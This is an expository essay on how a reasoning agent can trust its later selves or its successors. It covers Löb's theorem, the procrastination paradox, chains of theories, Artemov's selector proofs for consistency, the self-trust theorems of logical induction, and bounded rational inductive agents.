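The paradox also arises without proofs. The blog post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless line of agents that consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that consult it. Let bᵢ be the probability the oracle gives to the button being pressed by agent i or a later agent. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may do anything if it equals 1. If some bᵢ were below 1, then bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, so agent i would press for certain and bᵢ would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. Every bᵢ must therefore be 1, which leaves every agent free not to press, so all of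 them can be certain that somebody will press the button even if nobody ever does.

A deadline solves the problem, because the last agent that could press the button can't leave it to a successor. A penalty for delay also solves it. If pressing today is worth 1 and each day's delay reduces the value by a tenth, waiting is worth at most 0.9, however much the agent trusts its successors. But some goals don't fit this pattern. Someone who wants a civilisation to last for ever may think it much worse if the civilisation lasts a very long time and then ends.

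The button example exposes a gap in the agent's reasoning, because each judgement that the task will get done rests only on another such judgement. Real agents don't have endless time, and their tasks usually have deadlines or penalties for delay. That is a fair reply to the button example, but it doesn't fix the reasoning. The notebook would have the same fault if each entry cited an earlier one without end, since a theorem could then appear in it without anyone having proved it.

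### Longer chains and what they cost

The plain form of one alternative to descending through weaker theories fails. It uses an endless sequence of theories in which T₀ includes an axiom that T₁ is sound, T₁ includes an axiom that T₂ is sound, and so on. The theories differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can prove that anything provable in T₀ is also provable in T₁, with the numbers raised by one. T₀ would then prove its own soundness, which would make it inconsistent.

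Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition. In their version, which can start from Peano arithmetic, Tₙ endorses Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and an agent can check it for any particular n. But the theories can't prove that it always holds, which blocks the step from T₁ back to T₀. However, T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that ZFC is inconsistent. An agent using T₀ would therefore be consistent but hold a false mathematical belief. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, it would also be subject to the procrastination paradox.

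Fallenstein and Soares describe a better sequence, in which every theory is sound. Each theory proves that the next one is right about statements that some computer-checkable property holds at every time. "The agent never destroys the world" can have this form, and so can comparisons of expected utility if later rewards count for less. If nobody ever presses the button, these theories can't prove that someone will, because they are sound. An agent can approve an unlimited series of successors this way, but it has to move to a new theory at every step, so it still can't approve an exact copy of itself.

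Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposals gives the agent and its successors the same theory. It adds an unknown whole number κ and an axiom saying that if κ is greater than 0 and A is provable, then A holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. If the successor acts only on proofs that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that the action will be safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough, because the agent's own action takes one step. The theory remains consistent however large κ is, but it is hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that believed the theory, and the method works only for some goals. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* points out that such an agent can trust a copy of itself about later decisions but not about the one it faces now. If it watched a copy work out a hard decision, it couldn't save time by simply making the same choice.

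The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act if it has proved that an action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. This solves the notebook problem, because reading an entry adds only one more "provable". But the agent still can't approve a successor, because it would need to know how many "provable"s the successor's proof will contain, and it can show only that there will be some number of them.

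A more practical course is to give up on approving changes in advance. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems should require every modification to carry its own proof, so that people could prove things about the whole system even as its parts change. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each modification is checked individually. But anyone who relies on the proofs still has to assume that their underlying theory is sound, and the agent can't use a proof that nobody has written yet to decide whether to start a plan.

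### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

Some people think that the obstacle rests on a confusion, since everyone relies on their own reasoning without being able to prove it sound. On this view, an agent's belief in its logic is a belief about how the logic's formulas relate to the world, not a theorem of the logic. An agent that already acts on its own proofs in T could therefore accept proofs in T from anyone else, including a successor, without proving that T is sound.

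Assuming that T is sound only moves the problem to a stronger system. An agent that makes this assumption can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T. But the agent itself now relies on T plus the assumption that T is sound, a combination we can call T⁺. A successor that made decisions in the same way would also rely on T⁺, and the agent has no assumption that T⁺ is sound. It could add one, but it would then be relying on a still stronger system.

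Gödel pointed out in a 1951 lecture that someone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, and so knows something the axioms don't prove. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* extends this reasoning to a series of increasingly strong theories, each of which adds the consistency of the one before. The second incompleteness theorem still applies to each of them.

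A designer could stop the regress by adding a rule that the agent may leave any decision to a copy of itself. But under that rule, the agent at the button would wait forever. Such a rule needs a further condition, such as a deadline, to ensure that the agent or one of its copies eventually acts.

The objection is still right that Löb's theorem gives no reason to think that T is unsound, or that relying on it is irrational. If T is sound, the agent that refuses to go through the door loses 4 by insisting on a proof that no consistent agent could have. An agent may be entitled to rely on its logic by default, as Hieronymi suggests people are entitled to rely on their own agency. That would be a different justification from proof, and it would need its own defence.

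### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that accepts high probability in place of proof avoids part of the problem. The computer scientist Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. It can know those probabilities to within any margin of error above zero, but not exactly. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem still holds for such systems when "A is provable" becomes a statement such as "the probability of A is at least 0.9".

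The usual proof fails at rule 3. If A has a probability of at least 0.9, the system can be almost certain that A's probability is at least 0.899, or 0.8999, but not that it is at least 0.9. The last step of Löb's argument requires the two figures to match exactly.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample, so no other proof could succeed. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.9. It therefore also proves that if this probability is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1, because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the system would have to prove 0 = 1, which a consistent system doesn't do. An ordinary theory can't take the corresponding first step, because it can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

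This removes the argument that self-trust is impossible but doesn't show that an agent can have it. The counterexample concerns a sentence that the system has already refuted, whereas an agent outside the door needs to trust judgements about questions it hasn't settled. On learning that its later self will be at least 90% confident that a box is full, it should be at least 90% confident of this itself. That is the simple form of Dorst's Trust principle, and Armstrong's argument doesn't establish it. (Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, approaches self-trust through learning instead.)

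Whether an agent could use Christiano's system to approve its successors also remained open. Christiano and colleagues proved that suitable probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them, and an agent needs probabilities it can compute or at least approximate. The system is also subject to a probabilistic form of the procrastination paradox, so an agent using it could be certain that the button will be pressed and still never press it.

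## Proving soundness one case at a time

A consistent agent can't prove in advance that all its later proofs will be right, but it can prove a good deal about each one separately. For example, every derivation in Peano arithmetic (PA) has a code number, so PA's consistency amounts to an endless series of claims: 0 doesn't code a derivation of 0 = 1, 1 doesn't, 2 doesn't, and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves every claim in the series, because a computer can check what any given number codes, and PA can reproduce any finite computation. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it doesn't prove the single sentence "no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1".

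### Every instance without the general claim

The general sentence would need one finite proof that covers every number, whereas the proofs of the instances can all be different and can grow without limit. The gap also shows up in structures that satisfy PA's axioms but contain extra, "non-standard" numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Grobner (2026) gives the argument in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. PA doesn't prove the general sentence, so one can add its negation to PA without contradiction. Some structure therefore satisfies both PA and the negation, and it also satisfies all the instances, because PA proves them. In that structure, no ordinary number codes a derivation of 0 = 1, but a non-standard one does.

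Proving every instance of a general claim is a weak result on its own. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, PA proves each instance, because exhibiting the two primes is enough. Timothy Chow pointed out in *Provability of Consistency* (2019), a posting to a logicians' mailing list, that if proving every instance counted as proving the conjecture, then any proof of it, by whatever means, would make it provable by elementary methods. PA's ability to prove every claim in the consistency series is also no evidence that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including those claims.

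### How the proofs grow

A bounded version of consistency is the claim that no derivation of a contradiction has length n or less. The crudest way to prove it is to list every string of length n or less and check that none is such a derivation. If derivations are written in binary, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of length 100, and the number doubles with each extra digit.

Much shorter proofs exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known bounds. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a theory's proofs of its own bounded consistency must have length at least n^ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Pudlák later found proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of n, for a wide class of theories that includes PA and the set theory ZF. These proofs work because a short derivation can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and a theory can define truth for those formulas.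 For theories with finitely many axioms and a convenient set of proof rules, the length can be proportional to n but not much less.

Friedman's lower bound gives another route to Gödel's theorem. The sentence "no derivation of length n or less ends in a contradiction" has only about log n symbols, since n can be written in binary. If PA proved that no derivation of any length ends in a contradiction, it could prove each bounded version by substituting a number, in a proof of about log n symbols. For large n that is far shorter than n^ε, which contradicts Friedman's bound.

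The proofs probably have to be much longer when a theory must prove the bounded consistency of a stronger one. Pudlák conjectures that no fixed power of n is enough if T must prove the bounded consistency of T plus the axiom "T is consistent". Proving this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be hard. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who trusts only some weak system of reasoning. If such conjectures are true, any proof she accepted would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she would have little reason to stop looking for a contradiction.

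### Selector proofs

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, proposes a standard of proof for an endless series of claims F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. It asks for more than a proof of each instance and less than a proof of the general sentence. A selector proof has two parts:

- a selector s, which is a procedure that takes any number x and produces a proof of F(x);
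- a verifier, which is a single proof that the selector always works.

Writing "s(x) : F(x)" for "s(x) codes a proof of F(x)", the verifier is a proof in the theory of

∀x [s(x) : F(x)].

Artemov traces the idea to David Hilbert, who described a consistency proof as an operation on derivations together with a proof that the operation always succeeds. Requiring a verifier answers Chow's objection, because the truth of Goldbach's conjecture wouldn't by itself provide a verifier.

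An easy example combines a chain of theories that starts with PA, where each later theory adds an axiom stating that the one before is consistent. Any derivation in the combined theory uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some member of the chain. The combined theory has an axiom stating that this member is consistent, so the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. The selector finds the member and uses that axiom.

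For PA itself, the selector takes a derivation D and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a level n high enough to cover the most complex formula in D, measured by how its quantifiers ("for all" and "there is") alternate.
2. It writes down a definition of truth for formulas up to level n. Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can do so for each level separately. For every formula A up to level n, PA proves that A is true at level n if and only if A.
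3. It proves in PA that every line of D is true at level n.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true at level n, and concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

In the 2024 paper, step 3 repeats D to prove its lines and then applies the equivalence from step 2. Artemov's later version instead shows that D's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. In both versions, the procedure is simple enough for PA to prove that it works for every D.

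Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the verifier proves that every x has a proof that x is harmless, whereas the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable says that every x is harmless. In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Artemov traces the difference to PA's induction axioms. There are infinitely many of them, and the selector needs more and more as the formulas in D become more complex. If some finite list of axioms were enough for every D, PA could prove that list sound, and the general consistency sentence would follow. So Gödel's theorem rules out only selectors whose proofs all draw on the same finite list.

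### From provable in every case to true in every case

The step from "for every x, PA proves F(x)" to "for every x, F(x)" needs a reflection principle, which is a statement that what a theory proves is true. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, separates two kinds. Local reflection covers one sentence at a time:

□A → A.

Uniform reflection covers a whole class of claims in a single statement. For the instances of one formula F it is

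∀x (□F(x) → F(x)).

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving either kind in general. But PA proves a third kind, explicit reflection, which Gödel noticed in 1938. For any particular number m and sentence A, PA proves "if m codes a proof of A, then A". If m codes a proof of A, PA proves A by that proof. If it doesn't, PA can verify this by calculation, so the implication holds. Explicit reflection is a case check, since it needs a particular proof. It lets PA turn a selector proof into an ordinary proof of any single F(n), but never into a proof of the general claim.

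Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly what is missing when F is a property that a computer can check. In that case even a weak theory of arithmetic proves that

∀x □F(x) if and only if (T is consistent → ∀x F(x)),

where the box stands for provability in T. For one direction, suppose T proves every instance and some F(n) is false. T can verify by calculation that F(n) is false, so it proves both F(n) and its negation and is inconsistent. For the other, suppose that T's consistency would make every F(x) true. If F(x) is true, T proves it by calculation. If F(x) is false, T must be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including F(x).

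Now let F(x) be "x doesn't code a contradiction in W", for some theory W. Then T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when elementary arithmetic proves "if T is consistent, so is W". Gadsby credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović. When W is T itself, the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which holds whether or not T is consistent. So the mere fact that PA has a selector proof of its own consistency is no evidence that PA is consistent.

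The equivalence also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA⁺, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed this limit in 2019. If PA had such a proof, it would prove "if PA is consistent, so is PA⁺". PA⁺ would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Gadsby proves that repeating the method doesn't help, since a selector proof that there are selector-style proofs yields nothing beyond an ordinary selector proof.

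Below this limit, the method is useful. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov showed that the method works in PA for some theories slightly stronger than PA. PA also has selector proofs of well-known facts about whole numbers that it can't prove outright. One is that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches zero, although these sequences at first grow enormously.

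### Whether the notion is too weak

Heck (2019) objected in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* to an early version of the proposal, which counts a theory as consistent if it proves, for each n, that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. A weak fragment of PA proves that every theory containing basic arithmetic passes this test, including PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. As in the second half of Gadsby's proof, a consistent theory passes because it can check each n by calculation, and an inconsistent one passes because it proves everything.

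Artemov (2019) replied in the same discussion that he rejected the technical notion Heck had criticised and was proposing something different. Heck answered that Artemov's informal proof, once formalised, was just a proof of the notion he had rejected.

In the 2024 paper, Artemov distinguishes his selector from a fake one. The fake checks whether x codes a derivation of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the fake records the calculation, and if x does, the fake uses the contradiction to "prove" that it doesn't. Both selectors have valid verifiers, but only Artemov's comes from an argument that explains why D is free of contradictions. Grobner makes a similar distinction, in which the better kind of selector picks out the finitely many axioms that D uses and relies on a proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner extends this construction from PA to ZF and many stronger theories, and treats it as stronger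 than merely producing the instances but weaker than proving the general sentence.

Artemov gives the fullest reply in *Provability of Consistency* (2026). He argues that a consistency proof combines an informal mathematical argument, which would fail if the theory were inconsistent, with a formal version, which shows that the argument used no outside assumptions. Deciding which selectors are genuine takes informal judgement, but defenders of the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also need informal judgement to decide which formula expresses consistency. Artemov also argues that the usual formula is too strong because it covers non-standard numbers, which don't code real derivations. He concludes that the belief that a theory can't prove its own consistency is false.

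Artemov has a point about the formula, because Gödel's theorem is about one sentence, and it takes a further argument to show that no other formal result could count as a consistency proof. But the formal proof still can't reassure a doubter. Grobner's theorem doesn't assume that the theory is consistent, so PA with 0 = 1 added also has the better kind of selector proof. PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" added is consistent if PA is, and it has a selector proof of its own consistency even though it also proves that it is inconsistent. The informal argument separates PA from these theories, but it persuades only someone who already accepts PA's axioms. Artemov himself wrote in 2024 that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts the theory.

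### What a planning agent would gain

Artemov suggests that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. But these papers are about arithmetic and don't analyse planning, so any consequences for an agent that acts on proofs have to be inferred from the logic.

The agent outside the door has a later self that will open a box as soon as it finds a proof in T that the box is full. Explicit reflection has a selector proof of its own, so the agent can prove in advance that, for every proof p its later self might find, T will prove "if p shows that the left box is full, then it is full". The agent can therefore be sure that each later judgement will pass a case check, but an agent with an inconsistent theory could prove the same thing. A check that can't fail is no evidence of reliability, as with Roxanne's fuel gauge. To value the door at 10, the agent needs the box to be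 full, not just a proof that it is.

Gadsby's equivalence narrows the gap. A computer could check which box is full, because that depends on a digit of π. So the agent can prove that if T is consistent, its later self will open only a full box. The same holds for a successor, provided that a computer could check both which actions it takes and whether they are safe. The agent has to assume only that T never proves a contradiction, not that everything T proves is true. But T still can't prove this assumption, and an agent that adopts it is reasoning in T plus "T is consistent". By the Kurahashi–Sinclaire limit, T then doesn't provide even a selector proof of consistency for a later self that makes the same assumption.

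A bounded agent has another option if it knows that its later self will never write a proof longer than n symbols, for some fixed n. Pudlák's method shows that every line of a short derivation is true, so no such derivation reaches a contradiction. The agent could therefore prove that if its later self finds a proof of at most n symbols that a box is full, the box is full. It could then go through the door without assuming that T is consistent. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because each value of n needs its own proof, and the proofs get longer as n increases.

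The method requires the agent to do work beforehand, and the proof it needs may be longer than any of the proofs it covers. In that case, it would be quicker to look for the later self's proof directly, if the agent had the time and the information. If covering proofs of length n takes a proof longer than n, the later self also can't use the method to trust a successor with the same limit as its own, so each successor must work within a tighter limit than the last.

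## Self-trust reached by learning

A mathematician whose conjectures have usually been correct may come to trust her next one before proving it. Her record is evidence of how reliable her judgement is, though it doesn't prove that her judgement is sound. Researchers at MIRI have designed an idealised reasoner that comes to trust its later conclusions in roughly this way.

### Beliefs that change by thinking alone

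Ordinary probability theory doesn't describe an agent that changes its mind by thinking. Let A be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so anything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms of probability require an agent to be at least as confident in a claim as in anything that implies it. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore already be certain of A if A is true, and by the same argument certain that A is false if it is false, so it could learn nothing by calculating the digit.

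The Dutch book argument for the axioms shares this fault. A bookie who has calculated the digit can guarantee a profit from anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every Dutch book. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a more realistic standard by limiting the bookie's computing power.

### Credences as market prices

On each day n of an endless series, the reasoner gives every sentence A a price P_n(A) between 0 and 1, which serves as its credence in A. A share in A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its own prices. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences as the days pass. By day n, for example, it might have listed every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic (PA).

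A trader is a program that bets against the reasoner. Each day, it produces a strategy for how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n, such as n³. The theorem prover gradually rules out ways of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences, and the trader's holdings have a value under each assignment not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit.

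Suppose the reasoner always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover lists the sentence on day t, the trader has risked at most 50t cents by then, and it gains 50 cents a day afterwards. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, the trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1.

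A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader exploits, though traders can still win limited amounts from it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a reasoner. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single firm, gives each a budget, and finds prices each day at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

Suitable prices always exist because the number of shares a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could exploit a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents. Shares in that sentence would be worth $1 at any price below 50 cents and nothing at any other price, so a trader that bought in the first case and sold in the second would always win. A trader with a continuous strategy can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

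### Learning to trust a theory

Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of provable sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, … whose proofs get longer very fast. A logical inductor's price for Aₙ on day n approaches 1, even though the theorem prover may not reach Aₙ until much later. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 10 cents and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust later ones that he could not prove.

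A logical inductor also learns to trust the theory behind the theorem prover. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. A program that believed every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction would do the same. But if some program can quickly write out a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor also learns to reject the nth theory by day n, even if the contradictions take far longer to find. Selector proofs can't separate consistent theories from inconsistent ones in this way.

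The inductor's credence in the general sentence "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA's theorems never rule out a non-standard number that codes a contradiction. Similarly, no computable method whose beliefs become logically coherent in the limit can also approach certainty in every generalisation as it sees more instances hold.

### Why a predictable change would lose money

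The first theorem about later beliefs concerns quantities that a computation determines, such as the output of a program. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be an efficiently computable sequence of descriptions of such quantities, with values between 0 and 1, and write E_n for the inductor's expectations on day n. Let f(n) be some later day that the inductor can calculate by the time it arrives. Then

E_n(Xₙ) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(Xₙ)),

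where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, the inductor learns to expect today what it expects to expect later. For a sentence, this means that today's price matches the expected later price. This is the averaged form of Reflection, except that the later beliefs can come from thinking as well as from observation.

A trader could profit from any lasting gap between today's price and the inductor's expected future price. Suppose a share in Aₙ costs 50 cents today, and the inductor's expected price for it on day f(n) is 60 cents. The trader buys a share and sells, for 60 cents, a contract that pays the share's price on day f(n). On that day, it sells the share. If the price is then 73 cents, the trader receives 73 cents for the share and owes 73 cents on the contract. It keeps the original 10 cents whatever the later price is and whether or not Aₙ is true.

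If the reasoner expects the price to fall, the trader does the opposite. To limit its risk, the trader waits for the theorem prover to confirm the later price before trading again. If gaps of this size kept recurring, the trader's profits would grow without limit and the reasoner wouldn't be a logical inductor, so the gap must shrink to zero.

### Expecting no change, and expecting to go wrong

A match on average leaves room for serious distrust, as it did for Ann and the gambler's fallacy. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a reasoner that gives a sentence A a credence of 0.5 and is sure that it will later have time to work out the answer. But it also expects to react insanely. If A is true, its later credence will be 0, and if A is false, its later credence will be 1. Its expected later credence is

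0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

so it expects no net change.

In the two-box example, a distant digit of π decides which box is full, and A is the claim that the digit is even. This reasoner expects to calculate the digit correctly and then open the wrong box, so the door is worth nothing to it.

The Self-Trust theorem rules this out in the limit. Fix a threshold p and a small width δ. Let w be 0 if the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is p or less, 1 if the price is above p + δ, and (price − p)/δ in between. So w is a slightly blurred measure of whether the later credence exceeds p. Write 1(Aₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

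E_n(1(Aₙ) · w) ≳ p · E_n(w),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by E_n(w) gives the rough meaning. On the supposition that it will later be more than 90% confident of Aₙ, the inductor is now at least about 90% confident of it. This is a blurred form of Dorst's simple Trust principle.

For the reasoner that expects to react insanely, with p at 0.9, the left side is 0, because it never expects to be confident of a true sentence. The right side is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A trader can exploit this by making two trades on day n:

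- It buys, for nothing, a contract that pays w dollars if A is true.
- It sells 0.9 of a contract that pays w dollars in any case, which brings in 45 cents.

If the later price of A is 90 cents or less, w is 0 and neither contract pays anything. If the price is higher, the trader sells w shares in A for more than 90 cents per share, which covers what it owes on the second contract. If A is true, the first contract pays exactly what the trader owes on those shares. The trader keeps at least 45 cents in every case, and it can repeat the trade whenever the inductor shows the same distrust.

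### Why the threshold is blurred

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let Aₙ be a sentence stating that its own price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. If the later price is 50 cents or more, Aₙ is false. The inductor should therefore give Aₙ a credence near 0 now, conditional on that later price being at least 50 cents. A sharp version of the theorem would instead require a credence of at least 50%.

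The price of a sentence like this ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor gives Aₙ a very low credence conditional on its later credence being exactly 0.5, but a credence of about 0.5 conditional on its later credence being extremely close to 0.5. Exact knowledge of the later price would let the present self do better than the later one, and the approximate condition does not provide that knowledge.

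The blur also matters for the trader in the last example, which sells w shares on day f(n). The rules require w to vary continuously with that day's price, but a sharp threshold would make w jump from 0 to 1 at 90 cents.

### How far the later beliefs deserve trust

These two theorems relate the inductor's beliefs to each other, but other theorems relate them to the truth. Suppose the inductor prices infinitely many sentences in an efficiently computable sequence at about 80 cents, and each sentence is provable or refutable. If the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

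The proportion may never settle, in which case a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true if a particular distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should be 50% confident of each sentence. But if the block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far will have been true, and the reasoner will look severely underconfident even though its credences were right. The inductor's average error is guaranteed to approach zero if it learns the outcome of each prediction before making the next.

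The guarantees do not specify how long any of this takes. No program can calculate when the inductor's price for a provable sentence will have come close to 1 for good. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no method can do for every sentence. One could search for a proof while watching for a price that was too low after the calculated day. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so one of the two searches would always succeed.

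Early beliefs can also be almost anything. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days with any others leaves it a logical inductor. It could spend its first million days expecting to react irrationally to every calculation. Its early prices might also violate the logic of "and", with "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would give a credence in "A and B" given B of 1,200%, but the definition caps it at 100%.

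The Self-Trust theorem is also least informative about conclusions that the inductor hardly ever expects to reach. The theorem's shortfall shrinks to zero, but E_n(w), the expected chance of becoming confident, may too. If E_n(w) shrinks as fast as the shortfall, dividing the shortfall by it gives no useful bound on the inductor's conditional credence.

### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

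To leave a decision to its later self, an agent has to trust that self's estimates of payoffs, and trusting its credences in separate propositions isn't enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that covers estimates too:

E_n(Xₙ · w) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(Xₙ) · w).

Here w can be any weight between 0 and 1 that the inductor can calculate efficiently and that depends continuously on its prices up to day f(n).

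This gives a version of Good's theorem for thinking. Let X_a be the payoff of option a. Suppose the inductor's later self will divide its stake among finitely many options in proportions w_a that add up to 1, with almost all of the stake going to the options it then rates best. By the result above, the inductor's present expectation for the whole stake is about E_n(Σ w_a · E_f(n)(X_a)). For any single option, this is roughly at least as high as the inductor's present expectation of its later estimate, which matches its present estimate of that option. In the limit, the inductor doesn't expect to lose by thinking first, apart from the resources used in thinking and a small loss from dividing the stake.

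The argument assumes that the later self will act on its estimates, but a logical inductor only sets prices. The theorems don't prevent an agent from consulting those prices and then procrastinating.

The argument also needs every option to have a definite payoff, even those the agent won't take. If an agent at the door has proved that it will take the sure prize, it may have no sensible expectation of what would happen if it went through the door. Logical inductors have no guarantees about their credences conditional on a claim they can refute. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that, for related reasons, an agent can't safely make decisions just by maximising expected utility with an inductor's probabilities.

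### Testing hypotheses against their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues instead define rationality by the rewards an agent actually gets. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

A hypothesis in this theory is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its own estimates must not be too high on average in the long run:

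(1/T) Σ (estimate − reward) must have a limit of at most 0 as the number of rounds T grows.

Under the second condition, if any efficiently computable hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit. So the agent has to raise its estimates to match any hypothesis whose recommendations earn the promised rewards, and the first condition then requires the agent to earn rewards that good.

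Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between the value of a new distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and a sure amount x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. Since the agent always gets x by following it, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average more than 0.49, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below ½. To avoid overestimating, the agent must nearly always take the digit when x is below ½ and the sure amount when x is above ½.

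Comparing hypotheses by their average rewards can mislead, because the agent might test them in different circumstances. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. One policy picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above ½ if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tries the first policy mainly when every number is below ½, and the second mainly when some are above it, the second will look better although it never does better in the same round. Promises correct for this, since a hypothesis that recommends the largest number can promise exactly that number each time.

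To show that such agents are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n · i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so one that has lost all its wealth can eventually afford another test. But the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent's average overestimate from staying above zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

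### What the testing justifies

Under the auction, the agent that distrusted itself and never went through the door learns to go through it. Suppose the sure prize is 0.6 and the door pays 1 if the later self picks the full box, which it does 95% of the time. A hypothesis that recommends the door and promises 0.94 will then gain 0.01 per test on average, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it, whatever the agent believed at first. The same is true of every promise below 0.95, so the agent will end up going through the door in nearly every round.

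If the later self always picks the empty box, the tests reduce the agent's average reward only slightly. Suppose the hypothesis that recommends the door is first on the list and predicts a reward of 1, and its only rival is second and always delivers the sure prize. With the allowance above, the agent will try the door only about twenty times in the first million rounds.

This is a form of general trust that the agent earns by checking cases. It applies to a whole series of choices, including ones whose outcomes the agent can't calculate. But the example treats going through the door and picking a box as a single decision, and the theory covers only agents that maximise the reward of the current round alone. If the door and the boxes were separate decisions, going through the door would bring no reward in its own round, and the agent would learn to take the prize. The theory therefore doesn't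 show that an agent can rely on its later choices when it makes a plan with several steps.

It also guarantees nothing about a single irreversible choice, because its guarantees concern average rewards over an endless series, and no single round affects that average. Moreover, testing a hypothesis means doing what the hypothesis recommends. If a hypothesis recommends sinking and promises a reward of 1, the swimmer on the shore would have to sink to test it.

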